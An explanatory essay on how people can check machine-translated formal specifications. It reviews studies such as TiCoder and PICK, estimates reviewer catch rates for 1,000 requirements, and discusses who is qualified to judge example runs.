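Errors like these affect research on translation too, because researchers usually score a system against formulas or labels that experts supply. If the system makes the same error as the experts, researchers count the error as a success.

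Researchers who automate translation still tend to recommend human review. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecVerify, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn requirements into conditions that a verification tool checks in C code. Before the check, SpecVerify writes a readable document so that people can confirm it matches the original requirements. On nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin, SpecVerify reached 46.5% verification accuracy, about the same as an established NASA tool, with fewer false alarms. That figure doesn't measure translation accuracy, because many of the requirements were too hard for existing verification tools to decide.

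Wang and colleagues found that models occasionally misinterpreted specifications, and they concluded that human monitoring remains critical. That conclusion still seems right, because models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet make such mistakes too. The finding shows that someone or something has to check the document, but not that the people who read it will notice the mistakes.

### Ruling on one case at a time

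People do better when a program works out what the candidates allow and asks only whether a particular case is intended. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how TiCoder uses this method to choose between candidate programs:

1. The user describes a function. For example, it should accept text that consists of lowercase letters joined with an underscore.
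2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every program on every test and looks for tests on which the programs disagree.
4. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly. In the example, it might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc".
5. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function doesn't have to handle that input. After a yes or a no, TiCoder discards the programs that behave differently.
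6. After a few rounds, the user receives the remaining programs and the tests they have approved.

If p programs pass a test and f programs fail it, the test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger:

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

With six programs, a test that three pass and three fail scores 1, while a test that all six pass scores 0.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 people, more than half of them PhD students. For each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five. They chose correctly 40% of the time when they saw all five at once and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests. They also found the work less demanding with the tests.

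In another version, participants had to supply the correct output themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than when participants saw all five programs. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who supplied their own answer wrote 3.

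Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if TiCoder had proposed 3, some people might have wrongly accepted it. A wrong answer does more damage here than in ordinary review, because it eliminates every correct program. They therefore recommend letting users skip a question.

The study is small, and each person used each version only once. The tasks were short functions with clear answers, and the researchers had chosen tests that would eliminate at least one faulty program. The approved tests are only a partial specification, so cases nobody asked about remain undecided. For example, a decision about "aa_bb_cc" doesn't settle whether the function should accept "aa__bb".

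### From programs to formulas

The same method works for formulas, as ARTEMIS showed with a simulated user. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues) tested it on people. The paper's tool, PICK, gets several candidates from a language model and computes cases on which they differ. It handles LTL, rules about who may access what, and regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Users accept a case, reject it or say they are unsure.

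PICK allows for mistakes by eliminating a candidate only after two rulings against it. In early trials with a limit of one, many participants eliminated every candidate. The final candidate also needs at least one ruling in its favour, so it can't be chosen just because the others were eliminated. If no candidate remains, the user learns that the description was unclear, that the model misunderstood it, or that their own rulings conflict.

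For regular expressions and access rules, people were significantly more accurate with PICK than when they inspected the candidates directly. For LTL, novices using PICK did as well as people trained in it. This result is the best evidence so far that a reviewer doesn't need to know temporal logic if a program handles the logic and the list contains a good candidate.

Standard methods for learning a formula from a person also require the person to say whether the current guess is equivalent to the formula they have in mind and, if it isn't, to give an example that shows the difference. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) notes that many users lack the formal expertise to answer these questions, even when they know exactly what the system should do.

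The choice of example matters too. Danas (2016) found in a series of online experiments that minimal counterexamples, the smallest examples that reveal a problem, helped people in some cases and hindered them in others.

Some results are hard to judge from examples. A person can't easily tell whether a financial program has computed the right average over 10,000 transactions. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead give the user a plain-language description of the program, generated mostly by fixed rules. A language model marks the lines that may not match the request, and the user answers a specific question about each one, such as whether to drop incomplete records.

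They tested this with eight people, half of them with little programming experience, on eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had initially got wrong. Their method balanced accuracy and time better than three others, including TiCoder, though it slowed people down on short tasks. Only two people tried each combination of task and method, so the result is promising but not firm. The result may differ from Kaufman and Murali's because the descriptions follow the code closely and the questions direct people to particular lines.

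### A thousand requirements

Suppose a project has 1,000 requirements and the translator gets 12% of them wrong, about the same rate as in the satellite experiment. The catch rates in this calculation are assumed, not measured on any such project. The calculation also assumes that every mistake the reviewers catch is repaired correctly.

| | Reviewers catch half of the errors | Reviewers catch nine tenths |
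|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated at first | 120 | 120 |
| Caught and repaired | 60 | 108 |
| Still wrong after review | 60 | 12 |
| Share of all requirements still wrong | 6% | 1.2% |

Catching half of the wrong formulas is close to what the Python programmers managed on much smaller problems. Catching nine tenths is optimistic for people who only read the specifications, and it would still leave 12 wrong formulas that nobody has identified. To leave only one, reviewers would have to catch 119 of the 120.

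Reviewers also reject correct formulas. If they rejected 26% of them, as the programmers did with correct conditions, they would flag about 230 of the 880 correct formulas. If they also caught half of the errors, they would flag about 290 formulas in total, and only about one in five of those would be wrong. Someone would have to examine all 290, and might introduce errors into some of the correct ones while trying to repair them.

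A second reviewer catches a smaller share of the remaining errors than the first caught of the total, because some errors are much harder to see than others and the first reviewer leaves mostly those. Suppose there are 120 errors, 60 easy to see and 60 hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The first reviewer catches half of the total, leaving 60. After the second, about 49 remain, almost all of them hard, compared with 30 if the second had also caught half. Differences in difficulty this large are realistic. Among the Python functions that Kaufman and Murali examined most closely, the share of programmers who caught the fault ranged from 10% to 82%.

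Fatigue would probably make people's checking less reliable. In a pilot for the Python experiment, participants began to lose attention after ten conditions. At two minutes each, 1,000 requirements would take one person about 33 hours to check.

A project can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known mistakes among the formulas. If reviewers find 30 of 40 planted errors, they are probably catching about three quarters of the real ones, as long as the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. This would be a much better guide to their accuracy than their confidence is.

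### What to show a checker and what they must know

These results favour showing reviewers a few concrete runs, each with a specific question. The runs should include some that the formula allows but people might not want, because reviewers rarely find those unaided, and some that it forbids but people might want. It also helps to include cases on which plausible translations disagree, and to let the reviewer answer "unsure".

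A reviewer who works this way needs little logic, because the program determines whether the formula allows each run. They still have to know enough about the subject to judge the run, and how much that is depends on the case:

| Case the tool shows | Who can judge it |
|---|---|
| The lift arrives a day after someone calls it | Any passenger |
| The lift doors begin to open while the car is still creeping level with the floor | A lift technician |
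| The signal for the star tracker is on before the tracker is ready | An engineer on the satellite project |
| A tenant waits three weeks for a boiler repair | The landlord and tenant if they agree, otherwise a court |

None of these people needs a general world model, but together they know a great deal, and somebody has to send each case to the right person. If asked about the doors, a passenger might confidently reject a run that the technician would accept.

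A language model could judge the runs instead. Saha and colleagues tried this with Virginia's driving code, using two panels of language models to judge whether each run matched the text's intended meaning. Models don't tire as people do, and a broadly trained one might know about both lift doors and star trackers. But this gives a general model the job that the narrow approach reserves for people, and the model can't decide for the landlord or the court.

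Reviewers also have to know what the terms in a run refer to. If "here" means only that the car is near the floor, a passenger who takes it to mean level with the floor could approve a run in which people trip. Showing each term's designation beside the timeline would help prevent this.

Reviewers also need a way to report that a run omits something, because a timeline can't show a fact that the vocabulary has no term for, such as the weight on an aircraft's wheels.
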